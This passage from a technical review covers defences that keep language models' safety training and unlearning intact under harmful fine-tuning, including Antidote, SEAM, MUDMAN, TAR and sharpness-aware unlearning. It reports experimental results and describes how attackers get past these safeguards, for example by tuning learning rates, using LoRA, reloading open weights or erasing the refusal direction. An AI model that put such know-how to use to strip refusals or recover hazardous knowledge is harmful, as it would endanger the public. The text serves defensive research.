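### Pruning after a customer's fine-tuning

Pruning is more promising when the defender makes the last change to the model. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) consider a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data and then runs the result on its own servers. A few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Huang and colleagues tested four defences that act before or during fine-tuning. All of them weakened when the learning rate was high or training ran for many epochs, which some customers' tasks require. Antidote avoids this problem by pruning after fine-tuning.

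It scores each weight on a set of harmful questions and answers by multiplying the weight's size by the size of the input it receives:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

The company then deletes the weights with the highest scores, 20% of them by default. Unlike the ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots use, this score does not depend on retain text, so a weight that matters for everything the model does can rank near the top. Huang and colleagues deleted only 5% for a model fine-tuned on mathematical word problems, presumably because deleting more did too much damage.

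Antidote's benefit was modest when tested on Llama2-7B. The model was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, with harmful examples making up between none and half of the data. An automatic moderator flagged an average of 73.5% of the model's answers to harmful prompts without a defence and 60.9% with Antidote, while accuracy on the customer's task fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, pruning did not help, with 52.9% of answers flagged against 52.3% without it. These scores measure how often the model gives harmful answers, so they don't show whether it still holds the knowledge behind them.

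A company that keeps its model's weights private can repeat the pruning after every round of fine-tuning and control what it serves. If the weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune the model and run it privately, where the developer can't prune it again.

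## Meta-learning: choosing weights from which the knowledge is slow to relearn

Meta-learning includes an attacker's fine-tuning in the training objective. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes on the forget text, measures how well the attack works, and changes the weights so that it works less well. Pruning, by contrast, selects parts to delete by how the model uses them now and ignores the effect of later fine-tuning.

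The technique began with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine proposed in 2017. MAML searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. A defence instead searches for starting weights from which the model learns one subject slowly and everything else at the usual speed.

### The inner and outer loops

Let F(θ) be the ordinary prediction loss on forget text, which an attacker tries to lower, and R(θ) the same loss on retain text. In the simplest inner loop, the simulated attacker takes one fine-tuning step with learning rate α:

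$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta).$$

The outer loop then adjusts the original weights θ to minimise

$$J(\theta) = -F(\theta') + \lambda R(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the loss on forget text is still high after the attack. The second term is computed on the weights from before the attack, because ordinary users will run those.

To improve θ, the developer needs to know how the loss after the attack depends on the weights before it. Changing θ shifts the attacker's starting point, and it also changes the gradient that the attacker follows from there. The chain rule accounts for both effects:

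$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha H(\theta)\big)\nabla F(\theta') = \nabla F(\theta') - \alpha H(\theta)\nabla F(\theta').$$

Here ∇F(θ') is the gradient of F at the attacked weights, I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F. The Hessian describes how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Each step of a simulated attack adds a factor of the form I − αH, so long attacks soon require a lot of computation.

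The first-order version drops the Hessian term. The developer trains a copy of the model on the forget text, computes the gradient ∇F(θ') on the copy and applies it to the original, as if the two had the same weights.

For small α, the full outer gradient is roughly g − 2αHg and the first-order version is roughly g − αHg, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian at the original weights. Moving the weights along g raises the loss on forget text, as ordinary gradient ascent does. Moving them along −Hg makes the gradient smaller, so each of the attacker's steps achieves less. The first-order version therefore still favours weights from which the attacker makes slow progress, but only about half as strongly.

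The Hessian term also provides a workable way to distinguish meta-learning from training under tampering. Strict meta-learning differentiates through the simulated attack, so its gradient includes how a change to the original weights would alter the attacker's path. Training under tampering takes the attacked weights as given and computes only which change from that point would make the model worse on forget text.

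Researchers' labels often don't match the division between meta-learning and training under tampering. Many papers describe TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, as meta-learning, although it belongs with training under tampering. MUDMAN, a more recent method, has "meta-unlearning" in its full name but uses first-order gradients. Another method, SEAM, uses second derivatives without simulating an attack.

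### What can make relearning slow

A loss with a single weight shows how much a defence can gain from its choice of starting point. This is an illustration, not a model of a real network. Let the loss be

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} h x^2,$$

where x is the distance from the attacker's optimum and h is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. The gradient is hx, so each step with learning rate α multiplies the distance by 1 − αh. The attack succeeds when the distance has fallen to 0.1.

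| Starting distance | Curvature | Learning rate | Factor per step | Steps needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 22 |

Moving the model twice as far away adds only about seven steps to the attack. Halving the curvature doubles the length of the attack, but the attacker can cancel this gain by doubling the learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser, makes much of this adjustment automatically because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

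Because a real network has many weights, the defender can also make the loss flat in some directions and steep in others. Suppose the loss has curvature 0.5 in the direction that matters to the attacker and 15 in another direction. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.5, so the error shrinks. At 0.2 the factor is −2, so the error doubles in size at every step and training diverges. The attacker therefore can't simply double the learning rate. An optimiser that gives each weight its own step size may still get around this defence, but it is harder to undo than one that flattens every direction.

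The result of any test of these methods therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker may tune the learning rate. A defence can look strong against an attacker who uses one fixed learning rate but provide no benefit against one who tries five.

### An early version on a small classifier

Henderson and colleagues brought meta-learning into this field with *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They wanted to release models that people could adapt to useful tasks but not to a chosen harmful one, a goal they called task blocking. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, is close to the strict form of meta-learning, with an explicit inner loop in which a simulated adversary learns the harmful task and an outer loop that makes the adversary do badly.

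Henderson and colleagues tested their method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The useful task was identifying a person's profession, and the task to block was identifying their gender. The outer loop ran for 50,000 steps, with a simulated attack of 16 steps. The real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps, and the attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. The researchers found that the method largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender without harming its ability to identify professions.

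The test was fairer to the attacker than many later ones, because it let the attacker search over settings and fine-tune for many more steps than the simulated attacks did. But it covered only one pair of classification tasks, on a model thousands of times smaller than those developers now release. Classifying gender is also very different from recalling facts learned in pretraining. The defence used a lot of compute for such a small model, about 800,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning if every outer step included a full simulated attack.

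### Tying harmful training to general damage

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that slowing an attack is not enough, because an attacker can compensate with a higher learning rate or more data. Their method, SEAM, is instead meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

Let g<sub>h</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g<sub>b</sub> the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step changes the weights by −αg<sub>h</sub>, so the loss on harmless text changes by approximately

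$$\Delta L_b \approx -\alpha \, g_h \cdot g_b = -\alpha \, \lVert g_h \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert \, c,$$

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If c is positive, training on harmful examples also helps with harmless text. If it is negative, each step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. SEAM adds c to the training objective and minimises it, so that the gradients point in opposite directions.

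Lowering c means differentiating expressions that are already gradients, which brings in the Hessians of both losses. For a model with seven billion weights, a Hessian would have about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. Wang and colleagues avoid computing it, because the derivative of c needs only the product of each Hessian with a particular vector v. They estimate this product by moving the weights slightly along v and measuring how the gradient changes:

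$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The error shrinks with ε, but if ε is too small, rounding errors spoil the estimate. A value of 0.001 worked well in their tests, while 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more did not. Even with this shortcut, the cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

The full objective has two other parts. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The other trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, using refusals written by GPT-4o. Without this refusal training, the model's general accuracy fell almost to chance even before an attack.

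Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama-2-7B, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions and answers, and 4,000 ordinary instructions. Training made one pass through the data, in 500 steps with batches of eight. They then attacked the model with 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps. In the table, the harmfulness score is a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and general accuracy is the average over four standard tests. The results after the attack are averages over 20 runs.

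| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, SEAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

At the two highest learning rates, the defended model could only produce strings of disconnected words, so its harmfulness score was near zero. But at the lowest rate, it stayed harmless and usable after an attack that had a large effect on the undefended model.

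The cosine term seems to be responsible for the collapse. When Wang and colleagues removed it, attacks left general accuracy largely unchanged. When they kept it but cut its weight from 0.01 to 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 raised harmfulness to 67.5 and left general accuracy at 47.3. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original. After fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, the defended model scored 51.8% and the original scored 51.2%.

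Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general accuracy stays above 30. None of their main attacks compromised Llama-2-7B when it was defended with SEAM, but some defended models in their other tests were compromised. Llama 3 8B reached a harmfulness of 12.6 with general accuracy of 35.5, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 17.5 with 40.4. Llama-2-7B was also compromised, at 11.7 and 49.7, when the defence had trained on seven categories of harm and the attacker used the other seven. SEAM still helped in all three cases, since the harmfulness scores were far below those of undefended models under the same attacks.

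Collapse is also less of a deterrent when the weights are open, because the attacker doesn't have to repair the ruined model. Wang and colleagues tried to repair one with 50 passes through 10,000 examples, and its general accuracy never rose above 25.8. But an attacker can reload the original file and try different settings, and a failed run of 250 steps takes very little compute. SEAM therefore protects the model only if no setting works, however many the attacker tries.

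An attacker could try to avoid the collapse by training on harmless text at the same time. When 20% of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest ordinary, the defended model kept all of its general accuracy, and its harmfulness rose to 9.5, against 76.6 for the undefended model. In a second test, the attacker added a loss term for harmless text to the usual attack, and harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 as the term's weight increased from zero to 0.2. Both scores are just below the threshold of 10, and both tests stopped there. The model still collapsed when the attacker used very low learning rates, a quarter or a twentieth of the lowest rate in the main tests, for 50,000 steps.

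<br>

SEAM protects refusal, and these experiments do not show how it would work on unlearned knowledge. A developer could replace the harmful answers with a forget set, but hazardous and ordinary biology overlap so much that the two gradients might be hard to separate. Forcing them apart could make it hard to fine-tune the model for legitimate biology.

### MUDMAN and dormant circuits

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments to find which parts of existing unlearning methods make relearning harder. Almost every method raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning typically brought it quickly back down.

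One hypothesis for why simulated attacks help is that ordinary unlearning switches off the circuits that carry the knowledge without erasing them. An inactive circuit has no effect on the output, so it receives no gradient, and further unlearning cannot change it. If the developer trains a copy of the model on the forget text, the circuits become active again in the copy. The developer can then use the copy's gradients to find the weights that carry the knowledge and continue erasing it from the original.

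On this account, the simulated attack temporarily exposes the knowledge so that the developer can remove it, rather than helping the developer search for a flat or distant starting point. This also explains why a first-order gradient might be enough, because the developer needs the attacked copy only to locate the circuits.

MUDMAN stands for meta-unlearning with disruption masking and normalization. Each pass through its single training loop has these steps:

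1. At regular intervals, copy the current model to create a fresh adversary.
2. Compute the gradient of the retain loss on the main model, add it to a running average and use the average to update the model.
3. Train the adversary for one step on a batch of forget text.
4. Compute the gradient of an unlearning loss on the adversary.
5. Divide this gradient by its overall size.
6. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from the corresponding entry in the running average of retain gradients.
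7. Apply what remains to the main model.

Step 6 is disruption masking. Suppose the unlearning gradient for three weights is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the average retain gradient is (0.05, 0.4, −0.6). Only the first pair of signs agrees, so MUDMAN changes only the first weight. If u is the unlearning gradient, r the retain gradient and η the learning rate, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta R \approx -\eta \sum_{i:\, u_i r_i > 0} u_i r_i \le 0.$$

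For a small enough step, the update can't raise the retain loss as measured by r. About half of the weights pass this test at any time. Most unlearning methods let the forget term damage the model and rely on the retain term to repair it. Sondej and colleagues think it's better to avoid the damage, since pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values and repairing them takes a lot of compute.

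Masking may have another advantage, similar to SEAM's. When the unlearning loss is the negative of the ordinary prediction loss, the unlearning and relearning gradients point in opposite directions. MUDMAN then changes exactly the weights where relearning would, at that moment, make the model worse on retained text. An attacker who doesn't care about the model's general ability could ignore this damage.

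Step 5 divides the gradient by its size so that unlearning doesn't slow down as the gradient shrinks late in training. In a test on removing knowledge of Python from Pythia-14M, the forget loss after relearning was 8.51 with this step and 4.80 without it. Sondej and colleagues also restrict unlearning to the first weight matrix in each feed-forward layer, or the gating matrix where there is one. Changing these weights can switch a neuron off, and plain fine-tuning gives no gradient to a neuron that stays inactive, which is also why fully pruned neurons don't recover.

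### How MUDMAN performed

The main experiments used models of 14 million, 135 million and about one billion parameters. One task was to unlearn Python while keeping performance on Wikipedia text. The other was to unlearn molecular biology, using biology text from the Pile as the forget set. For each variant of the method, an automatic search ran 300 to 800 trials of unlearning and relearning. It rejected any trial that damaged the model too much, which in the WMDP-Bio test meant that general accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.

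Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40% and was ahead in every case they tested. However, they compared it only with TAR's core, which they adapted to their own single loop. They left out TAR's first stage, which adds noise to the model's representations, so the result does not show how MUDMAN would do against the complete method. They also measured loss or accuracy after a fixed amount of relearning, which does not show how many more steps a full recovery would take.

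Disruption masking accounted for most of the advantage over TAR. Removing the simulated adversary made the results clearly worse on WMDP-Bio but made little difference in some other tests. When Sondej and colleagues tried to unlearn a tendency to give cruel answers, the adversary did not help. They suspect such tendencies are shallower than knowledge.

Another experiment gives their hypothesis some support. They located the unwanted circuits once, using gradients from the original model, and then unlearned without an adversary. At first this worked about as well as the full method, but it fell behind as the weights changed and the old gradients went out of date. We would expect this if the adversary helps by continually revealing where the knowledge is. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the circuits going dormant or becoming active again.

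Sondej and colleagues also tried to slow relearning directly by reducing the gradients an attacker would use. They silenced activations that feed into a layer, turned a neuron's outgoing weights away from the incoming gradient, and adjusted weights to weaken the signal passing back through the network. None of this did as well as plain backpropagation. They see a parallel with Finn and colleagues, who found that second derivatives brought no improvement over the first-order version of their method, which takes less compute. The parallel is loose, because Finn and colleagues were trying to make learning fast, and because Sondej and colleagues weakened a few signals by hand rather than differentiating through an attack.

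The simulated attacker in these tests used little compute. On WMDP-Bio, relearning lasted 240 forward and backward passes, so at most 240 training steps. The optimiser was always plain gradient descent, with a fixed learning rate for each task. The developer got hundreds of trials to find settings that withstood this attack, while the attacker got none to find a better one. As the illustration with one weight shows, a defence can pass such a test merely by making the chosen learning rate too low. Sondej and colleagues also tried relearning with LoRA but dropped it because the results varied too much, probably because some random starting points worked better than others. A real attacker could run LoRA several times and keep the best result.

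### Attacks that the developer did not simulate

Critics say that meta-learned defences tend to be weak against attacks that were not simulated during training. The outer loop rewards any change that defeats the simulated attacker, including one that exploits that attacker's optimiser, data or number of steps. In that case, a good score against a similar attack is only weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

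SEAM is the clearest example, though its objective approximates an attack with a single gradient instead of running one. Wang and colleagues tested it against weight orthogonalization, an attack that involves no fine-tuning. The attack finds the direction in the model's activations that carries refusal and edits the weights so that they can no longer produce it. It succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts with SEAM and 99% without it. Fine-tuning the defended model on 500 more varied refusals cut its success rate to 36%, but the researchers chose this fix already knowing the attack.

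Other results suggest that these defences generalise to some extent. SEAM still reduced harmfulness when the attacker used categories of harm that were not in SEAM's training data, and the gender classifier's defence held for far more steps than the simulation had covered. In both cases, though, the attack was fine-tuning towards much the same goal.

Sondej and colleagues, who developed MUDMAN, have replied that meta-learning seemed fairly general in their experiments, but said they had not checked this rigorously. They instead attributed the modest fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy to the method still not being selective enough and to the biology text used for unlearning having little overlap with the test questions. They have since had good results without meta-learning. In their paper, they suggest using Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts to check whether a method removes knowledge or only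 makes it harder to recover.

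## Training under tampering: simulated attacks during unlearning

Training under tampering adjusts a model so that its safeguard survives a simulated attack. If a is a disturbance from some set of simulated attacks, the objective has the form

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The safety loss is low when the disturbed model still lacks the knowledge or still refuses harmful requests. As in meta-learning, the retain loss uses the undisturbed model.

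Training under tampering comes from adversarial training, which makes classifiers more reliable by training them on inputs altered to fool them. The unlearning methods make the alteration inside the model instead. TAR simulates whole fine-tuning runs, sharpness-aware unlearning makes one worst-case change to the weights, and latent adversarial training shifts the activations. Simpler disturbances take less compute to simulate but are less like the attack the model will face.

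### TAR and its simulated attackers

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) has two stages. In the first, Tamirisa and colleagues install an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. Their safeguard, random mapping, assigns a fixed random vector to each token in the forget text and trains the token's activations at every layer to line up with it. Training also includes the usual prediction loss on retain text to preserve the model's other abilities. In Llama 3 8B, random mapping lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

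The second stage adds the resistance. Each pass through the outer loop has these steps:

1. Copy the current model and pick a simulated attacker.
2. Fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, with 64 examples in each batch.
3. At regular points during the attack, such as every fourth step, compute the gradient of the safety loss on the copy, using forget text that the attacker does not train on.
4. Average these gradients, multiply the result by four and add the gradient of the retain loss on the original model.
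5. Use the total to update the original model, and discard the copy.

Applying the copy's gradients to the original is the first-order shortcut from the previous section.

The method treats each checkpoint in step 3 as the end of a separate, shorter attack. Reusing a single 64-step run saves a lot of compute, because running separate attacks of every length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 steps. Even so, the 750 passes in the biology experiment add up to 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, 96 times as many as in a standard 500-step test attack. Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

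Of the six simulated attackers for biology, two train on biology passages from the Pile, two train on a separate biology dataset, and two start with retain text and switch to the Pile passages at a random point. One attacker in each pair uses a learning rate of 0.00002 and the other 0.00004. All six use the AdamW optimiser and change every weight.

### Why TAR maximises entropy

The outer loop in Henderson and colleagues' method raised the attacker's prediction loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on language models, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack but stayed low in later steps.

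Averaging the attacker's loss over checkpoints can reward a defence that works only at first. Suppose the outer loop measures the loss at four checkpoints. One defence produces losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2, which average 11.5, while another keeps the loss at 10 throughout. The first defence gets the better score, although the attacker has succeeded by the second checkpoint.

TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

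$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy reaches its maximum, log V, when the model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so its maximum is about 11.8. At that maximum, the prediction loss on every token is also about 11.8, which means the attacker has made no progress. Because entropy has a limit, an extreme value at one checkpoint cannot make up for low values at the others.

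The limit may not be the whole explanation, since Tamirisa and colleagues also capped the prediction loss in their comparison. But with entropy as the target, TAR eventually resisted the simulated attack at every step. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the prediction loss never fell below 7, the loss when the right token has a probability of about one in 1,100. The same attack on LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the range where WMDP accuracy recovers.

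### How TAR performed in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others, most of them for 500 steps. The attacks varied in training text, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and whether they used LoRA. In the table, general accuracy covers the MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed knowledge, and the last column is the average over all attacks.

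| WMDP subject | Method | General accuracy before attack | WMDP accuracy before attack | WMDP accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
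| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The attacks reversed most of RMU's unlearning but little of TAR's. However, TAR lowered general accuracy by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Much of this loss depends on the weight given to the safety gradient. With a weight of one instead of four, the biology model kept 62.5% general accuracy and scored 39.9% on WMDP after the attacks. The heavier weight reduced the WMDP score after the attacks by another 4.7 points but lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points, which many developers would consider a poor trade.

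The averages also overstate how well the defence works, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. TAR held accuracy near chance in most of the tests but was less reliable against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. An average of 35.2% could mean, for example, that 21 attacks left accuracy at about 28% and five raised it to about 65%.

TAR probably does not remove the knowledge. When Tamirisa and colleagues skipped the first stage, random mapping, the model scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio before any attack, and attacks meant to restore its biology knowledge lowered that to 35.5% on average. The model trained with the complete method scored almost the same as this one after the attacks, so random mapping lowers the initial score but seems to add nothing to the resistance.

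Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when accuracy on the forget questions stays low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. TAR therefore seems to work partly like SEAM, by making the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning. A model with nearly maximal entropy produces nearly random words, so a multiple-choice score near 25% could reflect either collapse or ignorance of biology. Honest users could trigger the collapse by accident if their data contained forget text. Fine-tuning on economics was safe, raising economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% while WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

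The claim mentioned earlier, that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, comes from the first version of the paper. In the version published at a conference in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to only hundreds of steps. They had found two errors in the meantime. Their retain data contained a significant amount of forget text, which left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. A software library had also overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used. Qi and colleagues had noticed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the data. After the correction, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run beyond that.

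TAR was less effective at protecting refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues replaced entropy with a loss that favours refusals over harmful answers, and ran 100 outer-loop steps. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original model. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### A single worst-case change to the weights

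Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the long simulated attack with a single small change to the weights. They borrow sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique for finding weights where the loss stays low even if the weights move slightly. Researchers originally developed it to help models do well on new data. Applied to unlearning, the objective is

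$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change δ, of length at most ρ, that does most to undo the unlearning. If the loss is roughly a straight slope over such a short distance, the answer is to move directly uphill:

$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert_2}.$$

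With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and ρ = 0.01, the gradient has length 5 and the worst change is (0.006, 0.008). It raises the forget loss by about 0.05. In general,

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*) \approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert_2,$$

so SAM penalises a steep forget loss as well as a high one. At each training step, the developer computes the forget gradient, moves the weights by δ*, computes the gradient again there and applies this second gradient to the original weights. In practice, Fan and colleagues leave out second derivatives. The simulated attack costs one extra gradient calculation, where TAR needs 64 steps of fine-tuning.

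They tested SAM mainly on Zephyr-7B with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats forget text as examples to avoid. They also tried four other ways to smooth the loss. Random smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights, a gradient penalty adds the steepness term directly, a curvature penalty discourages rapid changes in the gradient, and weight averaging combines models from several points in training. The table shows their results converted to accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The attacks made one pass through the stated number of forget examples, except in the last column.

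| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| With random smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| With gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| With curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
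| With weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

SAM did best or tied for best in every attack, but its advantage over plain NPO shrank from 13 points with 20 examples to 8 points with 60. Fresh examples also helped the attacker more than repetition. The SAM model reached 41% after three passes through 20 examples and 55% after one pass through 60, though both attacks process the same number of examples. A developer could expect SAM to slow an attacker who has very little hazardous text, but its advantage shrinks with as few as 60 examples.

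General accuracy was already low with NPO alone. RMU kept MMLU accuracy at 57%, and adding SAM made it more resistant too, but still less resistant than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU changing only three of the model's layers, while an attacker can change all of them.

The simulated change is tiny compared with the change a real attack makes. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01, after finding that 0.001 helped little and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. A change of length 0.01, spread over about seven billion weights, moves each one by roughly 0.0000001. The first step of Adam, at the lower of the learning rates in TAR's simulated attacks, moves most weights by about 0.00002, which is well over 100 times as far. Training with SAM therefore never covers most of the weight settings that an attack passes through, and any benefit has to come from a flatter loss near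 the starting point. The results for random smoothing fit this explanation, since random changes do not imitate an attacker.

An attacker may be able to make up for a small gradient with a higher learning rate, as in the earlier example with a single weight, so flatness may not prevent relearning. The mathematics also assumes that the attacker's loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed. NPO's forget loss levels off once the forget text has become unlikely, but ordinary prediction loss keeps rising as the text becomes less likely, so the surface can be flat for the developer's loss but steep for the attacker's.

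Booster, which Tiansheng Huang and others proposed in 2024, also simulates a single step, but its purpose is to preserve refusal. It trains the model on safe answers and penalises how much one step on harmful data would lower the loss on harmful answers. For a small step, this penalty is again roughly proportional to the length of a gradient. Booster has no term that raises the loss on harmful answers, so it makes the model slower to learn to give them but is not designed to remove the knowledge they depend on.

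### Disturbing embeddings and activations

Vaccine, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also protects refusal. It disturbs the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, it adds a loss that trains the model so that its embeddings change less when disturbed. This should make the safeguard less sensitive to the shifts that harmful fine-tuning causes.

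Latent adversarial training aims at unwanted capabilities as well as unwanted behaviour. During fine-tuning, a simulated attacker shifts the model's hidden activations towards producing the unwanted output, and the developer trains the weights to prevent it. If h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta;\, h+\delta),$$

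usually with a retain term. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, the purpose is to bring out hidden capabilities so that training can act on them. This is close to Sondej and colleagues' account of why a simulated attacker helps MUDMAN. Sheshadri and colleagues found in 2024 that latent adversarial training could make other post-training methods more resistant to tampering.

O'Brien and colleagues combine latent adversarial training with circuit breaking, which pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. They consider the combination algorithmically similar to TAR. The simulated attacker can change the weights in TAR and the activations in latent adversarial training, which they see as the key difference.

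A single layer shows how closely the two are related. If the layer computes y = Wx, changing its weights by ΔW changes its output by ΔWx. For one token, this has the same effect as shifting the activations by δ = ΔWx. It also works in reverse, because the weight change

$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta\, x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

produces exactly the shift δ. If the input is (1, 2) and the attacker wants to raise a single output by 0.5, changing the two weights by 0.1 and 0.2 is enough.

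The equivalence no longer holds across many tokens. An attacker who fine-tunes the model must find one change to the weights that works for all of them, while the simulated attacker in latent adversarial training can choose a different shift for each, which makes it stronger in this respect. But the simulated attacker can act only at the layers the developer chose, and only within the limit ε. Fine-tuning can change every layer, and its effects build up over hundreds of steps. A model could therefore withstand every permitted shift and still relearn the material when fine-tuned.

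The main advantage of attacking activations is that the search takes little compute. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token at the output of each layer, compared with eight billion weights, and the attacker does not need an optimiser for the whole model. The developer can therefore run a new attack on every batch.

*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) narrows the search further by disturbing only selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. To choose the heads, the method freezes the model, multiplies each head's output by adjustable factors, and trains those factors to make the model better at predicting forget text. A penalty keeps most factors near their starting values, so the heads whose factors change most presumably matter most for the unwanted knowledge.

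Training then alternates between two steps. The first updates the weights with RMU. The second holds the weights fixed and adjusts shifts at the selected heads so that the model's answers on forget text match the original model's. These shifts simulate an attacker's attempt to restore the knowledge. However, Tian and Zhou describe the RMU step as running without the shifts, so it is unclear how training makes the weights resistant to them.

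They report that their method outperformed all the alternatives they tried on Zephyr-7B. After fine-tuning on just 10 forget examples, a model unlearned with RMU scored 48.4% on the test, compared with 64.6% for the original model. Their largest attack used only 50 examples, so even a clear lead over RMU is weak evidence of resistance to the 500-step attacks used to test TAR.

### Resistance beyond the simulated attacks

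All of these methods assume that resistance to the simulated attacks carries over to different ones, and some of it does. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but its resistance usually held for 500, even when the attacker used biology text not used in training. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, the resistance lasted longer. Fan and colleagues found that SAM also helped when the attacker fine-tuned on news articles, mathematics problems or film reviews. It made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts too, which do not change the weights.

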